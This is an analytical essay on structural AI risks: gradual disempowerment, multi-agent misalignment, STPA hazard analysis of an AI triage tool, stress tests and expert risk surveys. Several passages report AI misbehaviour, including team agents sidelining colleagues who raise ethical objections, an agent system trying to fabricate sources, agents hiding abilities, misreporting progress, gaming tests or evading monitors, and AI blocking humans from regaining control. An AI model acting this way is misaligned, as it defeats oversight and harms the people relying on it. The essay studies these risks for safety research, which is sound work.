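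If AI makes people less necessary to the economy, labour's share of national income should eventually fall. In the United States, that share was still close to its long-run level when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, so they were forecasting a change that hadn't yet appeared in that figure.

Hiring of young people might fall sooner, because employers have little reason to train people for work they plan to automate. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies will cut back on training for this reason, and think the cuts would speed up automation by leaving fewer skilled people to hire. But a weak job market could cause a similar fall in hiring.

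Rising wages would not show that the theory is wrong. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. When machines do nine-tenths of a job, the person who does the rest gets much more done and may earn more, until a machine can do that part too. This makes the theory hard to refute with early data, which should make people more cautious about both believing and dismissing it.

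### Many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is an abrupt disaster, such as an AI takeover. An accumulative risk consists of less severe harms that gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a crisis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's main scenario as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

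This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which society may run smoothly while people lose their say in it, because Kasirzadeh expects society to break down. If a society faces one serious crisis every ten years and has a 99.9 per cent chance of recovering from each, it has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century. If accumulated damage lowers the chance of recovering from each crisis to 95 per cent, the chance of getting through the century falls to about 60 per cent, even though the crises are no larger.

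Critics should question the calculation's assumptions that the damage lasts and that a society doesn't learn from one crisis how to handle the next. Robodebt did serious harm, but a court and a royal commission exposed it, which may have made a similar scheme less likely.

### Does alignment carry over from one agent to a group?

Großmann says that alignment doesn't compose, meaning that AI systems that are each aligned can still be harmful as a group. If so, developers can't show that a group is safe just by showing that each member is.

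In the clearest cases, each system serves a different person or organization. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a delivery company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where people need it most, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly, the aid could still go to the wrong places. Human negotiators have the same problem, so aligning each agent with the party it serves would not remove it.

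In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse in a team than on its own when everyone has the same goal. In ten of their twelve tasks, the model ran a consultancy that had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a problem that a real lender had solved with discriminatory loans. In the team version, copies of the model acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other. In the comparison, a single copy got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing the proposal.

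The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the researchers had made false stories attract more views. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams generally did better at business and worse at ethics than single copies did. An AI grader scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic had published for its models, and the single copies scored 2.9 points higher on average. Part of this gap came from single copies refusing the job, but they still scored 2.3 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

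The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents who only had to prepare a financial forecast didn't consider who might get hurt. When agents objected, the others ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

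A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better in two of the three settings. The ethics scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Team's ethics score compared with a single copy, Opus 4.1 | The same comparison, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the news task, single copies and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the difference between them stayed the same. The OpenAI models tested showed no consistent difference between single copies and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

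Shen and colleagues claim only that agents that behave well alone don't always behave well in a team, and their results support that. They don't show that teams of well-aligned agents will generally behave badly. Großmann acknowledges that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. An agent that drops a colleague from its emails for raising an ethical concern has arguably failed as an individual, and better training may correct it, as it seems to have done in the consultancy. Better training wouldn't help in the earthquake example, where no agent did anything wrong.

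### Could aligned advisers prevent it?

People with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them whether society was heading for trouble and what to do about it. Christiano wrote, in a reply to comments on his post, that AI systems which do what their users intend might help with other problems of this kind. An honest adviser would make it harder for a disaster to go unnoticed.

Noticing a harm may not be enough to prevent it. Consider five banks that could each hand all their lending decisions to AI. Each bank that does so gains 10 but weakens public oversight of lending, which costs every bank 3, including itself. A bank is therefore 7 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But if all five automate, each gains 10 and loses 15, leaving it 5 worse off than if none had. An honest adviser could explain all this to its bank and would still have to say that the bank's own best choice was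 to automate.

The adviser could also propose that the banks agree to a penalty of more than 7 for automating, which would be enough to make them all keep to the agreement. AI advisers could make such agreements much easier to negotiate and check, which is an advantage over the situations that worry Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They cite the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as evidence that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. But somebody would still have to enforce the penalty, and governments compete with each other too. The advice would be most useful early, while people still had the jobs, votes and control over the police they would need to act on it.

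### Votes, property and resistance

Voters could require a government to share the wealth from AI or to keep people in important jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but matter less, because politicians rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. This worry is weaker if the systems are aligned, since a minister who relies on an honest expert still makes the decision. The more serious worry is that a government could ignore an election. Today it would need officials and soldiers to cooperate, but an automated government might not.

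Property could protect people too, since anyone who owned part of the automated economy would share in its growth. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more valuable shares but get all their information from advisers that manipulate them. Alignment would largely solve that problem, but it wouldn't help people who own almost nothing. Shares are also easier to confiscate than skills. A government that seizes a surgeon's savings still needs the surgeon to operate, but it can run a seized automated factory without the former owners.

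Jedlička thinks accounts like these leave out the people who would fight back. He says Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

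This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike works only as long as the employer needs the strikers. Differences between countries could also help or hurt, because other countries could copy a cautious one, but it may fall behind a reckless one. Conflict is also dangerous in itself. Jedlička's main claim is that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

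### Is a company or a market an agent?

A defender of the agent picture might say that the danger is perhaps still a misaligned agent, but one made of many parts, since companies pursue profit and the production web seems to pursue growth.

The claim that economic and political structures are themselves agents is fairly convincing for companies. Assuming that a company wants profit helps predict what it will do. Its accounts, plans and board decisions also contain something like beliefs and desires, so even a realist about goals might accept it as an agent. A company can anticipate a new rule and lobby against it. If AI systems did all of its work, the company would hardly differ from one large AI agent, and researchers could ask the usual questions about its goals.

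A market is a less convincing example of an agent. It carries on after losing any one company because another takes over the business, but it has no plan and doesn't prepare for a ban that none of its participants has heard of. Critch says one could define agents broadly enough to include processes like this, but he thinks it would cause more confusion than it's worth. Calling a market an agent might also lead researchers to look for a goal to correct, when the useful change would be to the rules or the strength of competition.

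Critch thinks the two descriptions are compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body. One suggests giving every AI system a strong aversion to harming people, and the other suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both measures are probably necessary.

### Does losing control require AI that seeks power?

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that humans will probably lose control even if developers align AI with each user, and that humanity probably wouldn't survive long afterward. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* is more cautious. It says the problem could arise even if people prevent AI systems from seeking power, but that researchers disagree about how serious it is.

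Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the transfer of important decisions to AI, the loss of real human influence, and the loss of any realistic way to regain that influence. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't support the others. Organisations have begun to transfer decisions, but people keep real influence as long as they can still overrule or replace the system. A catastrophe would require that they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

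People might be unable to take back control because they had come to depend on automated systems for food and power. That wouldn't require the systems to resist, and people could probably recover slowly by rebuilding what they needed before switching anything off. Christiano was less hopeful in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that if AI systems did almost everything, they would be much more powerful than people and could clearly stop people from reversing the change. In that case, the loss would be permanent because AI systems opposed human wishes, so the agent picture is right about that step.

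If AI systems always obeyed someone, the people giving the orders would still have power. An automated army that crushed a protest on a president's orders would be a terrible misuse of AI, but humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost control to AI. That would happen only if even the owners and rulers couldn't change course. Competition could put them in that position if every country expected its rivals to conquer it if it slowed down. No government could then safely order its AI systems to stop, even though they would obey.

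Such a trap could last a long time, but the governments could escape it by agreeing to stop together, and their AI systems would carry out the agreement. People facing a hostile superintelligence wouldn't have that option. It is much harder to explain how obedient systems would let everyone die, including the people giving the orders. An account of human extinction without power-seeking AI would have to show that rulers couldn't reach such an agreement even when their own lives depended on it, or that they would notice the danger too late.

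## What would a field focused on non-agentic risks study, and how?

A field focused on non-agentic risks would study each deployed AI system as a whole, meaning the model together with its users, its operators and the institutions around them. Tests on a lending model can show how often its scores are wrong, but not whether the bank's staff still check those scores or whether an applicant with a wrong score has anywhere to complain.

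Researchers would mainly ask who depends on a system, who can correct it and what happens when it fails. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest asking whether errors stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. Robodebt did badly on most of these criteria. Government lawyers had doubts early on, but victims could generally contest only their own debts.

Engineers and psychologists have worked on such questions for decades in aviation, medicine and finance, so the field would start with many existing methods. Most of these need some adjustment, because a language model may acquire new abilities while it is in use, unlike a valve in a power station.

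### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The most fully worked-out method comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Older methods split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the figures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every component works as intended. For example, car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars couldn't be driven off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries' movement triggered it.

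System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback about it and maintains a model of its state. Accidents often happen because that model is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, their sensors produced a false touchdown signal. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements.

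The method has four steps, which are easiest to follow in an example. Suppose an emergency department buys an AI tool for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive. A nurse types in the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, and the tool returns a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Smarter Triage with AI in Emergency Departments* describes a tool of this kind already in use at UMass Memorial Health, an American hospital group. The nurse has little time to think about the answer, because triage takes only three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

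### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. In this example, they are the death or avoidable injury of a patient (L1) and longer waits for everyone because the department wastes its capacity (L2). The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances:

- H1: A seriously ill patient waits longer than their condition allows (L1).
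- H2: Patients with minor problems take up beds and staff that sicker patients need (L1, L2).
- H3: The department can't rank its patients by urgency (L1, L2).

H1 often results from under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are), and H2 often results from over-triage. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes that over-triage can also harm other patients by worsening crowding.

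"The AI gives a wrong answer" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it isn't on the list. Analysts who started from it might overlook other causes, since a patient with a correct score can still wait too long. Analysts also derive a constraint from each hazard. For H1, the constraint is that the department must see seriously ill patients in time, and if it doesn't, staff must find out soon enough to act.

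The losses considered in STPA needn't be physical. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, one of them a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The losses it lists for that program include the doctor's reputation and the patient's privacy as well as the baby's life.

### Who controls whom?

The second step is to draw the control structure, with the controllers that have most authority at the top.

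| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set rules for using the tool; decide how many nurses work each shift | Waiting times and complaints |
| Supplier | Updates the model | How often nurses accept the tool's level |
| Triage nurse | Assigns each patient a level and can change it later | The patient's appearance and answers; the tool's level |
| Triage tool | Recommends a level to the nurse | Whatever the nurse typed in |

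Nobody in the table regularly learns what happened to the patients. The supplier measures success by how often nurses agree with the tool, but agreement would also rise if nurses stopped checking it.

The order of the rows may be wrong too. Rismani and colleagues found that people can control an AI system in one setting and be controlled by the same system in another. The sepsis program officially supported doctors, but it would in effect constrain their decisions if the hospital required them to use it. The managers in our example might demand a written reason whenever a nurse departs from the tool's level, and also count how many patients each nurse sees per hour. The tool would then belong above the nurse, even though its code hasn't changed.

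### Unsafe actions and the reasons for them

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | The nurse doesn't raise a patient's level when the patient gets worse in the waiting room | H1 |
| The action itself is unsafe | The nurse assigns level 4 to a patient with early sepsis | H1 |
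| The timing or order is wrong | The tool displays its level before the nurse has looked at the patient | H1, H2 |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Managers keep the tool running after an update that nobody has tested locally | H1, H2 |

Leveson and Thomas want every entry to state the controller, the type of problem, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because no action here is always unsafe. For example, assigning level 4 is right for a sprained wrist but dangerous for sepsis.

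The last step is to work out why someone would take the unsafe action. Suppose a man with early sepsis took paracetamol at home, which has brought his temperature down to normal. The form has no field for medicines taken that day. The tool correctly calculates that people with such readings are rarely in danger and returns level 4. The nurse has seen the tool be right all week and has fifteen people waiting, so she accepts the level. The man waits four hours. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

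The hospital might not find out. Suppose a patient gives up waiting, goes home, and ends up in a different hospital the next day. Neither the nurse nor the supplier hears about it, and the supplier records the case as a success because the nurse agreed with the tool.

Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses can change what an AI system does faster than the people around it change their safeguards. Ordinary STPA doesn't usually consider such scenarios, because engineers developed it for systems with fixed capabilities. For example, an update might make the tool better on average but worse at recognising sepsis in elderly patients, a group for which the nurses had learned to trust it.

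Each scenario suggests a remedy that the hospital can test. It could add the missing field, have nurses record their own level before they see the tool's, recheck waiting patients every half hour, get data on later admissions from nearby hospitals, and try updates on its own past cases before accepting them. Most of these remedies change the work around the model, and none requires knowing whether the model has goals.

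### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Hospitals have begun to use the method. Six of the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* applied it to radiotherapy. The method takes a lot of skilled labour. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists led the analysis of a single treatment system, with a hospital team made up mainly of two more physicists and two radiation therapists.

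Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many others. They developed the method, so independent confirmation would be useful. Finding more scenarios is also only indirect evidence of safety, because some of them might never happen. We still need a comparison of accident rates between hospitals that used STPA on an AI tool and hospitals that didn't.

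The results also depend on the analysts' imagination. A team that had never heard of a patient masking a fever with paracetamol might not think of it, however carefully it filled in the tables. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

### Learning from near misses

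Researchers can later correct a hazard analysis if people report what happens in practice. The best-known model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names. To encourage reports, the regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

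Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. Suppose the triage tool badly misjudges one patient in 50,000. A hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year will see about one such case a year and may dismiss it as bad luck. If a hundred such hospitals share their reports, researchers can compare about a hundred cases a year and look for what the patients had in common.

For AI, the nearest public equivalent is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and relies largely on news reports. It helps researchers find examples, but journalists rarely write about near misses, and nobody can use the database to calculate how often incidents happen because it doesn't count the times nothing went wrong. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says shared incident reporting is in the interest of rival companies and governments, and compares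 it to aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data.

Incident reporting works only if someone notices the problem. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft knows it, but a creditworthy applicant rejected by five banks that use the same model may never suspect an error. Researchers therefore also need methods for finding harm that nobody has reported.

### Trials of people and AI together

Much of the research on AI in triage tests the tool by itself. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as a doctor for 53 per cent of children, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and 47 per cent for xAI's Grok 3. Both models were out of date when the study appeared in 2026. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that tools under-triaged between 2 and 17 per cent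 of cases, depending on the study and its definition of under-triage. None of the reviewed studies attributed serious harm to AI.

These figures don't measure how well a hospital's nurses would do when using the tool. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* reports that even a voice-based system designed with input from users had no formal assessment of whether nurses accepted it.

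A study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York comes closer. Nurses and an AI model each predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals and included predictions from more than 500 nurses. According to a summary by Epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and the model 85.4 per cent. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve on the model alone.

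Nurses may still be needed, because an average over 50,000 visits can hide a few patients whom only a nurse would have caught, such as the man who had taken paracetamol. The researchers also combined the two predictions statistically, rather than letting a nurse see the model's answer and then decide, which is where over-reliance arises.

A better trial would randomly assign shifts to work with or without the tool and include some deliberately wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. A second clinician would have to catch these errors before they affected a patient. The trial would also switch the tool off for a while at the end, as Pedersen and colleagues did with the colonoscopy software, to see what the nurses could still do without it.

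Such trials have to be large. To detect a fall in under-triage from 5 to 4 per cent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 6,700 patients with the tool and as many without it, and more if patients on the same shift tend to get similar treatment. The supplier may replace the model before the trial ends, so the findings about nurses will probably stay useful longer than those about the tool.

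### Stress tests

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve asked the 19 largest American bank groups to estimate their losses in a severe recession. It concluded that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The banks all used the same hypothetical recession, so the regulator could see how they would fare if they got into trouble at the same time.

A stress test for AI could begin with a simple outage. Suppose two triage nurses each take three minutes per patient with an AI tool and five without it. Together they can see 40 patients an hour with the tool and 24 without. If 30 patients arrive every hour, the queue grows by six an hour during an outage and reaches 48 after an eight-hour shift. The hospital can calculate this in advance, but a rehearsal would also show whether the newest nurses know how to triage without the tool.

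The same approach could find the credit squeeze from the loan example before it happened. A regulator would ask every lender in a region which firms would lose their overdrafts in the same hypothetical month, when a large employer closes. Each lender's answer might look prudent, and the regulator would see only by combining them that hundreds of sound firms had nowhere else to borrow.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test whether they could withstand failures in their computer systems, including systems bought from outside suppliers. These rules deal mainly with outages and cyberattacks. A test for a shared model that keeps running but gives everyone the same bad advice would have to examine the decisions themselves.

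Stress tests also depend on choosing the right scenario. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rates had risen sharply. The bank hadn't been part of the 2022 test, but a pass would have been little evidence about the danger it faced from rising rates.

### Simulated institutions

To study financial crises, which they can't run as experiments, researchers can put AI agents in a simulated market and change its rules. Großmann describes a proposal to do this with agents that share computing power or memory. The experiment would test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair stop the agents from using too much of these resources, and whether the group recovers after a failure.

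*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such rules as a governance graph, which specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. A companion paper applies the idea to AI agents that might collude in a market where firms choose how much to produce.

The rules of such a market have to make collusion unprofitable. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both cut their output to 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Collusion therefore earns each firm an extra 2 per round. If a monitor detects it one time in four, a fine above 8 makes it unprofitable on average. The fine works without changing the agents' goals, as long as those goals include making money and the monitor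 can recognise collusion.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) tried a different kind of institution, in which AI agents write a document and check one another's work. One agent drafts the text, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces these limits, so the third agent can't look at the sources. A draft goes forward only if it satisfies both reviewers.

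Over 474 small tasks, the checker classified 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed about 69 per cent of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds and at a cost of 29 cents each. On one impossible task, it first tried to invent the material. Five rounds later, without being instructed to, it declined and suggested alternatives.

This is an encouraging contrast with the simulated consultancy of Shen and colleagues, where agents that raised objections dropped off the email list. In Waites's system, the writer can't leave the reviewers out. But Waites acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that all the agents came from one family of models. A single agent with four more attempts might have improved as much. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under human direction, and its checker rejected six drafts in a row for describing features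 the system didn't have.

### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

Researchers can also change the surroundings in which real agents work. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive. Roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates, and the paper proposes equivalents for agents.

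Some of these would connect an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them. An agent might carry an ID, for example, with a certificate stating which tools it may use. Others would shape how agents interact with the world. An oversight layer, for instance, would let a person stop an action before it takes effect. The rest would deal with harm afterwards, through incident reports and through rollbacks that undo an agent's actions.

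A company can install oversight layers and rollbacks by itself and benefit immediately, whereas an ID is useless unless others recognise it. A rollback can restore a deleted file or reverse a pay rise, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers have made the most progress on IDs and much less on detecting and repairing harm, and some popular agents still ignore websites' requests to keep automated visitors out.

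Chan and colleagues leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. Their proposals would help a public office trace a thousand complaints to one sender, but they would not help it handle a thousand good complaints from different tenants, each with a valid ID.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people may gradually lose their say in decisions, and it would help to notice early if this happens. Official records are a poor way to detect it, as they were when the caseworker began to skim AI-drafted decisions.

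One could instead measure how much a nurse's own judgement changes the outcome. Take only the patients whom the tool rates as not urgent, and have the nurse record an opinion before seeing the tool's answer. Influence is then

$$I = P(\text{treated as urgent} \mid \text{nurse thinks urgent}) - P(\text{treated as urgent} \mid \text{nurse thinks not urgent})$$

Suppose that in the tool's first month, 90 per cent of the patients whom nurses considered urgent got urgent treatment, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, so *I* is 0.88. A year later, the figures are 35 and 2 per cent, so *I* has fallen to 0.33. A nurse still signs every decision, but nurses who disagree with the tool now usually defer to it.

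A fall in *I* is bad only if the nurses were right to disagree. If the tool is more accurate than the nurses, as the Mount Sinai model was at predicting admissions, patients may be better off. The hospital should therefore also plant some errors and count how many the nurses catch. If the tool is wrong about 3 per cent of patients and nurses catch 60 per cent of planted errors, about 1.2 per cent of patients will get a wrong level that nobody corrects, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

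Other institutions could collect similar figures. A benefits office could publish how many appeals reach an official with the power to change the result, how often that official changes it, and how many days the office could operate without its software. For AI companies, the Singapore Consensus mentions measuring how research work is split between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert controls, and whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated capabilities research. It says that even basic measures of this kind still need development.

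### Resilience as a goal

Most of these methods accept that some harm will happen and try to limit it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for this approach in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt to new technology even when it improves quickly. They recommend policies that would be useful in many different futures, such as better incident reporting and stronger public institutions, because people disagree deeply about which risks are real. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few points of failure.

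Großmann agrees that AI affects the world through people and institutions, but replies that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks. For example, an overwhelmed council might adapt by using AI to sort complaints, which adds another system that can make mistakes. Resilience also takes years to build, so the case for relying on it is weaker if organisations adopt AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

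The idea gained official support in 2026, when the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a separate research area alongside risk assessment, development and control. It did so because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The new area includes monitoring how AI spreads and who uses it, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for agents. The Consensus also lists institutions that could help avoid gradual disempowerment, but describes it as uncertain whether existing ones will adapt in time. For now this is a list of research priorities with few results, and much of it concerns misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

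### Why progress would be hard to see

Progress on resilience is harder to measure than progress on a model's behavior. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a model refuses dangerous requests more often, but they may wait years for a crisis to test a country's resilience and still not know what would have happened without their work. "Resilience" is also vague enough that people can claim almost any project increases it. Researchers would need to commit in advance to outcomes they can measure, such as the time it takes to notice a planted error, the proportion of wrong decisions that people reverse, or the time an office needs to resume work without its AI.

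Natural experiments are scarce as well. If a government introduces a system everywhere at once, researchers have nothing to compare it with. Governments could fix this at little cost by introducing the system in some districts before others, in random order, but they would have to accept that the comparison might embarrass them.

The field's greatest weakness is that its findings are often useless unless someone with power acts on them. Government lawyers had warned by 2014 that Robodebt might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and known how to mitigate them, but that market incentives weren't enough to prevent them. An AI company can adopt a new training method by itself, but requiring banks to take a joint stress test needs a law, or at least a determined regulator.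 This is a reason for the field to study how institutions adopt safeguards, and to include people who know how regulators and courts work.

### Which methods would also catch an agent?

STPA can include AI agents without much difficulty. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows a controller to be a person, a team, a program or an agent built on a language model. Leveson and Thomas also distinguish control from obedience, so the method has never assumed that components lower in the control diagram will obey those above them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

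An agent that hides its abilities makes that constraint hard to satisfy. When the Mars lander's sensors gave a false signal, they weren't responding to the engineers' checks. An analyst can write "the agent misreports its progress" into a loss scenario, but the usual remedy of adding more feedback fails if the agent controls the new feedback too. Planted errors reveal how well people and tools catch ordinary mistakes, but a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

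Methods that collect evidence independently of the agent are more robust. A record of hospital admissions or bank balances that the agent can't edit will show harm whether it came from a bad formula or a hidden goal. Incident reports from outsiders will too, once someone notices the damage. Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers and rollbacks most useful against misuse and misalignment, and Pierucci and colleagues designed their governance graph for agents that may deceive people to pursue their own goals. The graph's fines would still not deter an agent that cared more about something else than about the penalty.

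Outage rehearsals may be the most useful overlap with research on power-seeking AI, although they don't test the AI itself. Carlsmith's argument requires that people fail to regain control from systems that seek power, and one reason they might fail is that they can't manage without those systems. A hospital that has practised a week of triage without its AI tool can switch the tool off as soon as anyone becomes suspicious of it and keep triaging patients.

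## Are non-agentic risks neglected, and how should research effort be divided?

Many of the methods for studying non-agentic risks come from older fields, and people in those fields may already be doing much of the work. Critics of the agent picture usually say that AI safety research neglects these risks. That claim depends on how many people work on each kind of risk, which is hard to check.

### Counting papers

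In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as keeping a model reliable when someone tampers with its inputs, or working out why it gave a particular answer. They were responding to a habit of treating AI safety and existential risk as one subject, which they thought could drive away people who care about safety but don't expect an AI catastrophe.

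The review is evidence against the complaint that AI safety researchers study little besides rogue superintelligence. It is less useful for judging whether they neglect structural risk. Research on tampered inputs doesn't assume that a model has goals, but it is still research on a model, and it wouldn't have found the credit squeeze. Researchers could do plenty of work on systems without goals and still do very little on banks, courts and competition.

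Any count of research on agentic and non-agentic risks depends on where one looks and how one classifies the studies. A study of nurses using a triage tool will probably appear in a nursing journal and never mention AI safety. Research on a model's internal activations might help someone find a hidden goal or a faulty medical rule, so it could count towards either kind of risk.

Lists of AI risks include non-agentic ones, but a risk can appear on every list without anyone working to reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification that sorts most of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, only one of which is mainly about an AI pursuing goals of its own.

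### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study to find out which of the 24 risks matter most. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Before each new round, the panellists see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. This panel had 272 members from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

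Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

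| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical mitigations | Panellists claiming expertise | Does it require an AI with its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 | Sometimes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 84 | No |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 80 | No |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 | Yes |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 68 | No |

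Two other socioeconomic risks, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, also stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Like all 24 risks, those from many AI agents interacting stayed at 5 per cent or more. One panellist thought these multi-agent risks were more a catalyst for other dangers than a danger in themselves. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off when something went wrong.

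On these figures, experts thought concentration of power was about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The difference of about a point is not meaningful, since the 95 per cent interval for concentration of power alone runs from 12 to 25 per cent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the figures together, because the categories overlap.

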